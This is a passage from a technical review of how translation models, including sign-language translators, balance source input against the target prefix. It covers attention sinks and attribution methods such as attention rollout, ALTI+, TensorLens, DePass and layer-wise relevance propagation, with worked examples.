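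In one test, both models had to begin a German weather forecast with "ab den" ("from the"). The gloss-free model continued with "afternoon hours" and described rain or snow easing in the Alps, which the signer had not said. The gloss-trained model abandoned this opening and described a strong low over the North Sea, close to the reference translation. Masking or replacing the video also affected the gloss-free model's predictions less than the gloss-trained model's.

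This result isn't directly comparable with the 2024 one, in which the text model relied more on video than the gloss model did, though it appears to conflict with it. Both of Hamidullah and colleagues' models produce text, and one of them uses glosses only as a training aid. Both also use decoders from pretrained text models (T5 and mBART), which have learned far more about which word usually comes next than a 16-entry model could. Their experiments do show that producing text doesn't by itself make a decoder rely on the video.

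In *Exploring Pose-based Sign Language Translation*, Železný, Straka and colleagues (2025) trained a T5 model to translate American Sign Language into English. They traced the output back to the frames with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how the output responds as the input grows from zero to its real value. Averaged over their better translations, the attributions showed a clear diagonal, which they describe as agreeing with SignAttention. The two agree only partly, because SignAttention found the diagonal with glosses but not with text. Their model was also weak, as the best BLEU score in their comparisons was about 2.5 out of 100. They did not compare self-attention with cross-attention, so that part of the 2024 study has still not been replicated.

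Železný and colleagues also found that the decoder's cross-attention weights were oddly high for the last few frames of almost every clip, and in some clips for long stretches where nobody was signing. Text translation models show a very similar pattern.

### A token that turns the source down

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this pattern while studying word alignment, the task of matching each output word to the source word it translates. Attention weights do this poorly. The researchers trained a six-layer German-English model, with four heads per layer, on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. In the layer that aligned words best, about 61% of the errors came from matching English tokens to the German end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark.

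These errors turned out to have a function. Because the end-of-sentence token's value vector is almost zero in every head, attending to it shrinks the cross-attention output. To see by how much, let $w$ be the weight that a head gives this token and let $\bar c_t$ be the output the head would have if all its weight went to the other source tokens in the same proportions. Leaving out the fixed bias,

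$$c_t = (1-w)\,\bar c_t + w\,f(e_{\text{end}}) \approx (1-w)\,\bar c_t .$$

Suppose $\bar c_t$ has length 5. The cross-attention output has length 4 when the weight on the end-of-sentence token is 0.2, and length 0.5 when the weight is 0.9. In both cases, the residual connection carries the prefix information past the module at full length. If the residual vector also has length 5, the source's share of the sum of the two lengths falls from 44% to 9%.

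Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe this as skipping the source, but the other source words always keep some attention, because a softmax weight never quite reaches 1. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weights on the final tokens, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. So even when the decoder relies less on the source, its remaining attention tends to fall on sensible words.

Which token serves as the switch depends partly on chance, since in one of the five training runs it was the final full stop. Anyone measuring the effect in a new model should therefore look for source tokens with unusually short value vectors rather than assume that the end-of-sentence token is the switch.

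The researchers also compared the encoder output at these final tokens with the output at all other source positions, and the cosine similarity was consistently negative. They suspect that the final tokens contain very little information about the sentence. However, the negative similarity only shows that their vectors point in a different direction from the others, which could also be true of informative vectors.

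### Which words use the switch

If the decoder relies less on the source when the prefix is enough, it should do so more often for predictable words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often English tokens of each word class placed more than half of their attention on the final source tokens.

| Word class | Examples | Share attending mainly to the final tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adpositions | of, by | 49.1% |
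| Particles | to, not | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | because, if | 30.7% |
| Nouns | report | 24.0% |
| Coordinating conjunctions | and, or | 23.8% |
| Adverbs | often | 17.3% |
| Proper nouns | Burtone | 16.0% |
| Pronouns | she, it | 14.0% |
| Adjectives | afraid | 13.1% |
| Verbs | thank | 12.4% |
| Determiners | the, a | 9.4% |
| Numbers | seven | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | has, would | 4.5% |

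The top of the table is as one would hope. The decoder uses the switch for about half of adpositions, and an adposition can follow almost automatically from the word before it, as "of" follows from "afraid" in "She is afraid of dogs".

More surprisingly, determiners and auxiliaries are at the bottom. They use the switch less than nouns do, although they are function words too and one would expect a decoder to write determiners mostly from the prefix. In the same study, function words often attend to the next content word, which may help explain this result. The decoder may need to know which noun is coming to choose between "a" and "the". If so, it reads the source at a determiner to find that noun, not necessarily to translate a German determiner.

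The figure for nouns probably includes some word endings. The model splits uncommon words into pieces, and the last pieces often attend to the final tokens because the first piece makes the rest easy to predict. But proper nouns also get split, and their figure is only 16%, so splitting can't fully explain the figure for nouns.

### Does the switch follow the prefix?

The table is indirect evidence because it uses word class as a stand-in for how much each prediction relies on the prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this reliance more directly for the sentence with "ladies and gentlemen". They added a little noise to the source or to the prefix and measured how much the probability of each reference word varied. "Gentlemen" relied heavily on the prefix, and so did "by", which follows "begin". The first piece of the name "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, while the later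 pieces also depended on the first.

The norm of the cross-attention output followed the same pattern. This is encouraging because the two measures have little in common. One is the size of a vector inside the decoder, and the other is how the final probability changes when the input is disturbed. But the comparison rests on two plots for a single sentence, without a correlation coefficient, so it makes the norm a plausible guide to reliance on the source but doesn't establish how good it is.

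A year later, Ferrando and colleagues quantitatively analyzed 1,000 sentences. They found that attention to the end-of-sentence token correlated with the residual connection's contribution, most strongly in the last layers. They take this to show that the decoder uses the token to skip the source.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic. The contributions of the residual and the source tokens add up to 1, and the end-of-sentence token contributes almost nothing. When it takes attention weight from the other source tokens, their total contribution tends to fall, so the residual's has to rise. The correlation confirms that attending to the end-of-sentence token reduces the source contribution in a trained model. It doesn't show whether the decoder does this at the right moments, which the word classes and the noise test address. A stronger test would block attention to the final tokens while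 the model runs and check whether words like "of" come out the same.

### The same habit in larger models

Both the 2021 study and its 2022 follow-up mainly used six-layer models, which are small by current standards, but the basic observation has held up well in larger ones. Ferrando and colleagues found similar value norms in M2M, a translation model with 418 million parameters that covers 100 languages. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a later multilingual model, the end-of-sentence token receives about 83% of all cross-attention in translation involving four African languages, while words with content get about 12%.

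The 83% average also affects how to interpret the switch. In the small German-English model, heavy attention to the final tokens distinguished certain words from the rest. If the average is 83%, most steps must attend heavily to the end-of-sentence token, whether or not they rely on the prefix. The model could compensate with longer value vectors for the other words. In that case, only the differences between steps would be informative, and a fixed threshold such as one half would be of little use.

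Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention but has little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites findings that these tokens have very small value vectors in BERT, in image models and in the language models Llama and OLMo. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token has useful information for the head, the weight goes to a token that adds little to the output. One modification adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which allows the weights to total less than 1. According to the survey, this reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, which strongly supports the explanation.

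However, a sink does not always turn a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks and found two kinds of sink. When the task required a head to do nothing at times, the model learned a sink with a value vector near zero. When the task was to pass information about the whole input to every position, one token became a hub, with a value vector as long as those of ordinary tokens. The attention weights alone would look much the same in both cases.

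This matters for the still frames in the sign language videos. Železný and colleagues suspect that their model uses these frames, which contain no signing, to store information about the whole translation. If so, heavy attention to them would mean that the decoder is using the source. But if the value vectors there were close to zero, the decoder would be getting almost nothing from the source through that attention. Measuring the norms of these vectors would be a simple way to find out.

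Even a very small value vector may have an effect. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in language models that also process other kinds of input, the small value vectors from the sinks add a shared bias to every token's output. Strengthening the outputs in that direction consistently improved performance. It isn't known whether the end-of-sentence token has a similar role in translation models, but a near-zero norm doesn't rule it out.

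## Following source and prefix through the layers

From the second decoder layer on, self-attention reads states that already contain source information, so its output no longer comes purely from the prefix. In the German example, the state at "afraid" may pick up information from "vor" in the first layer. In the second layer, self-attention can carry that information to the state at "of", which the model uses to predict "dogs". A comparison of module sizes would attribute this information to the prefix, although it came from the source.

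The gap between the size of a module's output and the origin of the information can be large. Suppose cross-attention supplies 20% of the state in each of six layers, at every position. Examining the layers one at a time gives a source share of 20%. But the 80% that each layer keeps already contains source information from the layers below, and only the pure prefix part keeps shrinking. After six layers the prefix part is down to $0.8^6$, or 26%, so the source share at the top is

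$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%.$$

The result also depends heavily on depth. If cross-attention supplies the same 20% per layer, the source share after 12 layers is 93%. Cross-attention would have to supply only about 11% per layer for an even split between source and prefix after six layers.

### Multiplying attention weights

The simplest way to combine layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed for encoders. Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of one state that comes from another. It averages the weights over the heads, and it accounts for the residual connection by assigning half of each new state to attention and half to the old state at the same position:

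$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 A^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

An input token can reach a final state along many paths, each passing through one position per layer. The share of a path is the product of the proportions along it, and the token's share is the sum of the shares of all its paths. The matrix product $R$ gives this sum for every token at once.

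Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and rollout's advantage almost disappeared, with a correlation of 0.13 against 0.09 for the plain weights.

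Rollout can't measure the balance between source and prefix. Cross-attention weights always add up to 1, so rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection would assign 50% of every cross-attention step to the source. The source share after six layers would be $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98.4%, for any six-layer model, sentence and decoding step. Measuring the balance requires calculating the residual connection's share from the model's actual vectors.

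### Scoring a contribution by its distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights. Their method is called ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It starts from the exact split of layer normalisation that Kobayashi and colleagues had worked out, which turns the output of an attention block into a sum. For decoder self-attention, the sum is

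$$u_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} T_{t,j} + \epsilon,$$

where $T_{t,j}$ is the vector that position $j$ contributes after the attention weights, the projections and the normalisation. The vector for the current position, $T_{t,t}$, also includes the residual connection. The term $\epsilon$ collects the biases, which receive no share.

ALTI then measures how close each contribution is to the whole output. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the entries of two vectors:

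$$d_{t,j} = \lVert u_t - T_{t,j} \rVert_1, \qquad b_{t,j} = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert u_t\rVert_1 - d_{t,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert u_t\rVert_1 - d_{t,k})}.$$

A zero vector is at distance $\lVert u_t\rVert_1$ from the output, so the difference in the numerator measures how much closer the contribution is to the output than a zero vector. Entries where the contribution has the same sign as the output raise its score, while overshooting or having the opposite sign lowers it. If the contribution is no closer than zero, the method clips its score to 0. Dividing each score by the total makes the shares add up to 1.

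Suppose a block's output is $(3, 1)$, made up of $(1, 1)$ from the source and $(2, 0)$ from the prefix. The output has a Manhattan length of 4, and each contribution is at distance 2 from it, so each scores $4 - 2 = 2$ and the split is 50/50. The Euclidean norms, about 1.41 for the source and 2 for the prefix, would give the source 41% and the prefix 59%, even though the prefix adds nothing to the second entry.

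Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà prefer distance for two reasons. The states of a Transformer tend to point in similar directions, while the contributions that make them up vary more in direction, so a contribution's direction is informative. A few entries also have unusually large values, which dominate the Euclidean norm.

The evidence favours distance, at least for ranking tokens. One test used BERT models trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. It removed the words that each method ranked highest and measured the average drop in the probability of the original answer. On short sentences from film reviews, the drop was 0.074 for rollout, 0.134 for norms and 0.317 for ALTI. A version of ALTI with Euclidean instead of Manhattan distance reached 0.300, so most of the gain came from using distance, not from the type of distance. ALTI's rankings also varied less than those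 of gradient-based methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting point. But a method can rank tokens correctly and still get a group's total share wrong, and these classifiers have no prefix.

### The cut into tokens changes the share

The distance score is awkward when the source consists of several tokens, because the source's share can depend on how its vector is split among them. Suppose the source vector $(1, 1)$ in the last example is the sum of two tokens' contributions, $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The output is still $(3, 1)$ and the prefix still adds $(2, 0)$. The first source token is at distance 3 from the output and scores 1. The second is at distance 5, further from the output than a zero vector, so it scores 0. The prefix scores 2, so the source's share is one third.

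| How the source is divided | Source share by distance | Source share by norm |
|---|---|---|
| One token, $(1, 1)$ | 50% | 41% |
| Two tokens, $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ | 33% | 69% |

The model performs the same computation after the sum in both rows. The norms also change, here in the opposite direction, because the two source vectors are long but partly cancel each other.

Clipping can also raise the source share. Suppose the prefix contributes $(3, 1)$ and two source tokens contribute $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which cancel. The first source token scores 1, the second is clipped to 0, and the prefix scores 4, so the source gets a 20% share even though its net contribution is zero.

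Cancellation can affect the balance between source and prefix because the prefix enters cross-attention as one vector, the residual, while the source enters as one vector per position. A recording may have hundreds of positions, which leaves a lot of room for cancellation, but only on the source side. Adding up the source vectors before scoring them would avoid the problem within a layer, but the score would no longer show which source token mattered. If the separate and combined scores gave very different source shares, the total would be hard to trust.

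### Adding up the shares in the decoder

Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI to translation models under the name ALTI+. For each decoder layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Score the self-attention block as above. This gives the share $b_{t,j}$ of each prefix position in the block's output $u_t$.
2. Score the cross-attention block in the same way. Its output is a sum of one vector per source position and one vector for the residual $u_t$. The source positions get the shares $a_{t,i}$ and the residual gets $r_t$, and together these add up to 1.
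3. Divide the residual's share among the states that self-attention read. Position $j$ gets $r_t\, b_{t,j}$.
4. Divide each of those parts again, according to how much source information the state at position $j$ already contained.

Let $\sigma_t^{\ell}$ be the source share of the state at step $t$ after layer $\ell$. The embeddings contain no source information, so $\sigma_t^0 = 0$, and the steps combine into

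$$\sigma_t^{\ell} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{S} a_{t,i}^{\ell}}_{\text{new from the source}} + \; r_t^{\ell} \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{t} b_{t,j}^{\ell}\, \sigma_j^{\ell-1}}_{\text{already in the states}} .$$

The value after the last layer, $\sigma_t^{L}$, is the source share of the prediction, and $1 - \sigma_t^L$ is the prefix share. If every $r_t^\ell$ is 0.8, the recursion gives the 74% from the beginning of this section, whatever the self-attention weights are.

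When positions differ, self-attention does affect the result. Suppose that after the first layer, the source share is 60% in the state at "afraid" and 20% in the state at "of". In the second layer, cross-attention supplies 10% of the state at "of". Another 30% comes from the state at "afraid" and the remaining 60% from the old state at "of". The new source share is

$$0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.40 .$$

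Only 10 of these 40 percentage points came through cross-attention in the second layer. Another 12 (0.60 × 0.20) came from the old state at "of", and 18 (0.30 × 0.60) came from the state at "afraid".

ALTI+ finds the share of each prefix token by multiplying the matrices with entries $r_t^{\ell} b_{t,j}^{\ell}$ over all layers. The share of each source token also depends on the encoder, since the vector at "Hunden" contains information from its neighbours. ALTI+ therefore multiplies the matrices of the encoder's layers together and applies the result to each $a_{t,i}$. This changes how the source share is distributed among the source words but not its total, because everything in the encoder comes from the source, so someone who only needs the balance between source and prefix can skip this step.

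In the six-layer German-English model that Ferrando and colleagues trained, on average 41% of each encoder output came from the source token at the same position. In M2M, a larger multilingual model, the figure was above 47%. They contrast this with earlier work on another encoder, where a gradient-based method gave a figure of only about 10%. Even there, a trained probe could identify the original token 93% of the time, so a small contribution from a token doesn't mean that its identity has been lost.

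ALTI+ counts the start token as part of the prefix, which matters most at the first step. If cross-attention contributed 20% in every layer, ALTI+ would attribute 26% of the first prediction to the start token, even though that token provides no information for choosing between "She" and "He". Comparing first steps with later ones is therefore risky unless the start token has its own column in the results.

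### Translating into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to compare M2M's translations between English and four other languages. French and Spanish had over 100 million translated sentence pairs for training, while Zulu and Xhosa had fewer than one million. The source share was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. The researchers report this drop only for the two low-resource languages, and describe the French and Spanish pairs as similar to each other.

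They hypothesize that the model was trained on so little Zulu and Xhosa that a prefix in either language affects it the way a damaged prefix does. The model then tends to ignore the source, as it did in their experiments with induced hallucinations. English in the prefix would make this less likely. They say the hypothesis needs further research.

The hypothesis depends on a low source share being a sign of hallucination, but Xu and colleagues, using a different method, found a slightly higher source share in hallucinated translations. Word structure could also explain part of the drop. Zulu and Xhosa use one long word where English uses several, and the model is likely to split that word into many pieces. Once it has written the first pieces, the prefix may be enough to predict the rest, which would lower the average source share even in a perfect translation. Comparing only the first piece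 of each word would test this. A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to check whether the translations with the lowest source shares are the ones detached from the source.

Part of the source share may also have nothing to do with a sentence's meaning. M2M uses language tags to mark which languages it is translating between. If a tag is among the encoder's tokens, its contribution counts towards the source share even though it carries no information about what the sentence means. In a Spanish-English example, the tags contributed about equally to almost every output token, but less to words such as "Williams" and "hobby", which look the same in both languages. The prefix shares in the same example made sense, with "For" relying on "thanks", "Williams" on "Mr." and "into" on "introducing".

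### What the method assumes

The recursion is exact arithmetic, but the shares it combines are approximations.

**Feed-forward blocks.** ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the layer normalisation that follows them. This doesn't affect how it tracks contributions between positions, because a feed-forward block works on each position separately. But the block can amplify the source's contribution and suppress the prefix's, or the reverse, and ALTI+ assumes that it leaves their shares unchanged. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà found that adding the missing normalisation to ALTI made a negligible difference for BERT, but they did not add the feed-forward block.

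The method uses the attention weights from the finished run without accounting for what produced them. At step 5, the prefix "She is afraid of" helps to direct cross-attention to "Hunden" instead of "Angst". The method then counts all the information that arrives from "Hunden" as source and attributes none of the choice of "Hunden" to the prefix. A prefix that mostly affects where the decoder attends in the source would therefore look unimportant.

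Multiplying shares across layers assumes that a state passes on its source and prefix contributions in the same proportions it contains them. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write this assumption as an equation in which each state is a weighted average of the states below it. But a real layer can pass on more of one contribution than the other. Suppose the prefix adds $(2, 0)$ to a state and the source adds $(0, 2)$, so each has a share of 50%. If the next layer's value projection reads only the second entry, everything it passes on comes from the source, but multiplying shares still attributes half of it to the prefix.

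In the fluid picture, source information also cannot be removed. Once the recursion labels part of a state as source, that part keeps the label, and every layer can add more, so the lowest source share among the positions can never fall from one layer to the next. A trained decoder, however, could use one layer to cancel source information that an earlier layer added. The 74% in the constructed example comes entirely from treating source information as permanent.

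ALTI+ gives every candidate word the same source share. ALTI-Logit, the method in the 2023 paper, instead weights each contribution by its effect on one token's logit.

### Deep models and noisy products

Multiplying many layers together also tends to erase differences between positions. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed rollout with the Dobrushin coefficient, a measure from the theory of random processes. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows of the matrix, so it is 0 when all positions have the same shares and 1 when two positions have no sources in common. If there are two tokens and each attends equally to both, their shares after one layer of rollout are 75/25 and 25/75, and the coefficient is 0.5. After six layers it is about 0.016, and both tokens have shares of nearly 50/50.

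Biccari and colleagues found that this levelling increased with depth in models trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. The multiplication alone can produce much of it, so they warn that matching rows are not evidence that a model has learned anything. They explicitly use rollout only to describe how attention spreads information, not as a faithful account of what caused a prediction.

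In ALTI+, the source share moves towards 100% as depth increases. Suppose cross-attention supplies 15% per layer at one decoding step and 25% at another, and each state otherwise draws only on itself. The source shares are 62% and 82% after six layers, but 98% and 99.9% after 24, so the gap between the two steps shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 2. For the same reason, source shares from decoders of different depths are not comparable. In a deep decoder, plotting the share after every layer would be more informative.

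Others have responded by not multiplying all the layers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) criticises full aggregation as noisy in deep language models, where information can weaken over long distances and states can become too similar. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) found that rollout accumulated noise from the early layers of an image model, and that multiplying only a selected range of layers gave better estimates of which image patches mattered. Selecting layers may help to rank tokens, but it doesn't suit measuring a source share, because the result depends on which layers are chosen. With a source share of 20% per layer, multiplying three of the six layers would give 49%, while multiplying all six would give 74%.

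### Carrying vectors instead of shares

A more thorough alternative is to split each state into a source vector and a prefix vector, send both through every layer, and measure them only at the end. A value projection that uses only the second entry would keep the source vector $(0, 2)$ and remove the prefix vector $(2, 0)$, as the model does. *DecompX* (2023) did this for encoder-only classifiers, with one vector per input token, and carried the vectors through to the output scores.

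The feed-forward block still needs a rule for dividing its output between the source and the prefix. In the earlier example, the prefix contributed 3 to an inner unit, the source contributed −2, and the unit's output was 1. Two recent methods divide that output very differently.

| Method | Rule | Prefix part | Source part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorLens | Multiply each contribution by the unit's output divided by its input, here 1/1 | 3 | −2 |
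| DePass | Divide the output by a softmax over the contributions | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Both pairs add up to 1, so both methods can reconstruct the model's state exactly, apart from how they handle biases. But the source has a strong negative effect on the unit under the TensorLens rule and almost no effect under the DePass rule. The DePass result also depends on how the source is divided into tokens. If two source tokens contribute −1 each, the source part rises from 0.007 to about 0.035. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the source share is right.

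Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, express the whole Transformer, including the feed-forward blocks, as one linear operation for a given input. To compare it with other methods, they masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's final state moved. On an image model, their better version scored above 0.82, and every method that combined ordinary attention matrices scored below 0.6. On BERT it scored above 0.158, against less than 0.09 for the others. The results for language models that predict the next token were less conclusive, although TensorLens always came first or second. The method needs a lot of memory, and Atad and colleagues tested it only on models with up to about a billion parameters.

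Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested *DePass* on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer by much more than removing those chosen by rollout or gradient-based methods. When they kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well. Like ALTI+, DePass and TensorLens treat the attention weights as fixed, so their scores for the prefix leave out its role in directing attention to the source.

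Another approach replaces the score used within each layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's state changes at the end of the encoder layer, after the feed-forward block. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied it to encoder-decoder speech recognisers, with one set of scores for earlier output tokens and another for audio frames. Calculating a source share from these separate sets requires a further rule for combining them.

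The experiments with TensorLens and DePass used encoder-only and decoder-only models and did not include ALTI in their comparisons, so they do not show how much ALTI+'s source shares would change if the vectors went through the feed-forward blocks. Testing this on a translation model would take little compute, because measuring the balance requires only two vectors per decoder state, one for the source and one for the prefix.

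## Tracing one predicted token back to source and prefix

ALTI+ gives "dogs" and "cats" the same source share, so explaining why the model chose "dogs" requires a method that works backwards from that word's logit, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP began as a method for explaining image classifiers, and Voita and colleagues adapted it to translation models to measure how much they rely on the source relative to the prefix.

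### Handing the logit back

At each decoding step, the method takes the highest logit and divides its value among the units of the layer below. Each unit's part is its relevance, which it passes on to the units that fed it, and so on down to the input tokens. If $f$ is the logit and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, the total stays the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f \qquad \text{for every layer } l .$$

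This is the conservation principle. It holds if each unit $j$ passes on exactly what it received:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = v_{ij} R_j, \qquad \sum_i v_{ij} = 1 .$$

Unit $i$ then adds up everything it receives from the layer above. Versions of LRP differ in how they choose the proportions $v_{ij}$.

In an encoder-decoder model, every decoder layer reads the encoder output through cross-attention, so each layer passes part of its relevance to the encoder. The method collects these parts and propagates them through the encoder to the source tokens. The amount left in the decoder changes from layer to layer, but the total over all source and prefix tokens should still equal the logit.

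For example, suppose a two-layer decoder gives "dogs" a logit of 8. The upper layer passes 3 to the encoder and 5 to the lower layer, which passes 1 to the encoder and 4 to the prefix tokens. The encoder receives 4 in total and divides it among the German words, so the source share is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

With the total scaled to 1, the two shares at step $t$ are

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} R_t(y_j) .$$

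The second sum leaves out the start token, so it is empty at step 1. The source share at that step is therefore 1 by definition, and Voita and colleagues sensibly plot their results from the second token on.

### One neuron, three source shares

Conservation fixes the total but not how to divide it. Consider a unit with two inputs from the source, worth +3 and −1, and one from the prefix, worth +1. Its value is 3. Voita and colleagues use the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative inputs separately. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ adds to unit $j$ and $b_j$ is the bias, the rule is

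$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+} + b_j^{+}} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-} + b_j^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where the plus sign keeps only positive values and the minus sign only negative ones. They set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so only positive inputs receive relevance. A simpler rule divides each input, with its sign, by the unit's value. The table applies both rules to the example, along with the version that weights positive and negative inputs equally.

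| Rule | Source input +3 | Source input −1 | Prefix input +1 | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Signed | 100% | −33% | 33% | 67% |
| Equal weight ($\alpha = \beta = \frac12$) | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Every row adds up to 100%, so conservation can't tell us which one is right.

Voita and colleagues chose the positive-only rule after looking at heatmaps of the contributions. They write in a footnote that the patterns did not look reasonable with equal weights. The reason may be the one visible in the table, where the −1 gets half of all the relevance just because it is the only negative input, even though it lowers the unit's value. Still, choosing a rule by whether its maps look right is risky, because the maps then tend to confirm what the researchers already expected.

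The positive-only rule discards all evidence against a prediction. If the source input of −1 became −2.9, the source would add a net 0.1 to the unit and the prefix would add 1. The positive-only source share would still be 75%, but the signed share would drop to 9%. The positive-only share also depends on how the source is divided. It would be 67% if a single source input supplied +2 instead of two inputs supplying +3 and −1.

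But signed shares can become enormous. With +3 from the source and −2.9 from the prefix, the unit's value is 0.1, and the shares are 3,000% and −2,900%. The positive-only rule keeps every share between 0 and 100%, which makes averages over many sentences much more stable.

The bias complicates conservation, because a positive bias in the denominator takes some of the relevance. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), conservation holds only up to what biases and stabilisers absorb. (Stabilisers are small constants that prevent division by zero.)

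The rule ignores activation functions such as the one in the feed-forward block. In the earlier example, the prefix contributed 3 to an inner unit and the source contributed −2, so the positive-only rule gives all the relevance to the prefix.

Softmax and layer normalisation don't fit the rule, since they aren't weighted sums. Voita and colleagues approximate them by

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\, x_i ,$$

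where $n$ is the number of inputs. The second term is the slope times the input, and the first divides the function's value at zero equally among the inputs. They treat residual connections the same way. Passing relevance through the softmax has a useful consequence. The prefix can receive credit for directing attention to "Hunden", which ALTI+ leaves out.

### What changes the source share in translation

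Voita and colleagues trained six-layer English-French models on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same source and output lengths, for instance 20 and 23 tokens. Other lengths gave the same patterns. Averaging matters because the method can be inaccurate for a single prediction, according to *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*. The page only compares patterns between conditions and avoids statements such as "the source usually contributes x%".

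In the model trained on a million pairs, the source share fell during the translation and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The researchers suggest that a longer prefix makes it clearer which source words to use, while keeping the translation fluent takes more control. This is plausible, but a longer prefix also has more tokens to receive relevance, so the fall needs to be compared with a baseline. The sharp drop at the end is harder to explain by prefix length, because the prefix is only one token longer than at the previous step.

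They also used entropy to measure how widely the relevance was spread over the source tokens. Entropy rose until about two thirds of the translation was finished and then fell, but it was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. The model therefore seems to rely less on the source when ending a sentence, but to spread that reliance over more source tokens.

Over a whole translation, the source's end-of-sentence token contributed much more than tokens at other positions, yet in the German-English models its value vector was usually almost zero. Both results can be true. LRP traces relevance through the encoder, so it credits the token for information that the encoder has moved to other positions. It may also credit the token for attracting attention, even if the token adds almost nothing when attended to.

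Voita and colleagues tested mismatched sources and prefixes by giving the model random prefixes from other sentences in the evaluation set. The source share fell at every position, even when the random prefix was one token long. The remaining source relevance was also spread widely, as if the model could not identify which source words would help to continue the sentence.

They interpret this as the model falling into a hallucination mode. The drop shows that a fluent but unrelated prefix changes the balance, at least by this measure, but the share doesn't show whether the output was detached from the source. The comparison also involves different words, because the method always explains the top candidate, and a random prefix usually changes the top candidate.

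The source share was higher and the relevance was more concentrated with prefixes the model had generated than with reference translations. The researchers think this is because model translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering.

During ordinary training, a model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Voita and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it. Minimum risk training samples whole translations from the model and adjusts it to make the better ones more likely. They used 50 samples per sentence plus the reference, scored with a version of BLEU. Word dropout, a simpler method, replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. They applied it to the output side in one model and, for comparison, to the source side in another.

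| Training | Source share with the model's own prefixes | Source share with random prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher than with ordinary training | Highest of all the models |
| Word dropout on the output side | Higher than with ordinary training | Higher than with ordinary training |
| Word dropout on the source side | No noticeable change | Lower than with ordinary training |

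The dropout results are good evidence that the measure reflects how much the model relies on each input. Making one input less reliable during training should teach the model to rely on it less, and with random prefixes the source share moved in the expected direction for both kinds of dropout. Minimum risk training also concentrated the relevance on fewer source tokens, while both kinds of dropout spread it out. Earlier research had found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, which fits a higher source share. Voita and colleagues did not test whether the higher share causes the reduction.

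Models trained on more data generally had a higher source share and more concentrated relevance. Training length could explain part of this, because the one-million-pair model trained for about 57,000 batches and the 2.5-million-pair model trained for 220,000 batches that were twice as large. The models with the four largest datasets all trained for about 600,000 batches of the same size, so training length is less likely to explain differences among them.

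During training of the one-million-pair model, the source share first fell, then rose, and then slowly fell again. After about 20,000 batches (12,000 according to the web page), the distribution of relevance over tokens was already close to its final form. A source share from a half-trained model could therefore be misleading, and two models with the same share may be at different stages of training.

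### Adding up changes to one logit

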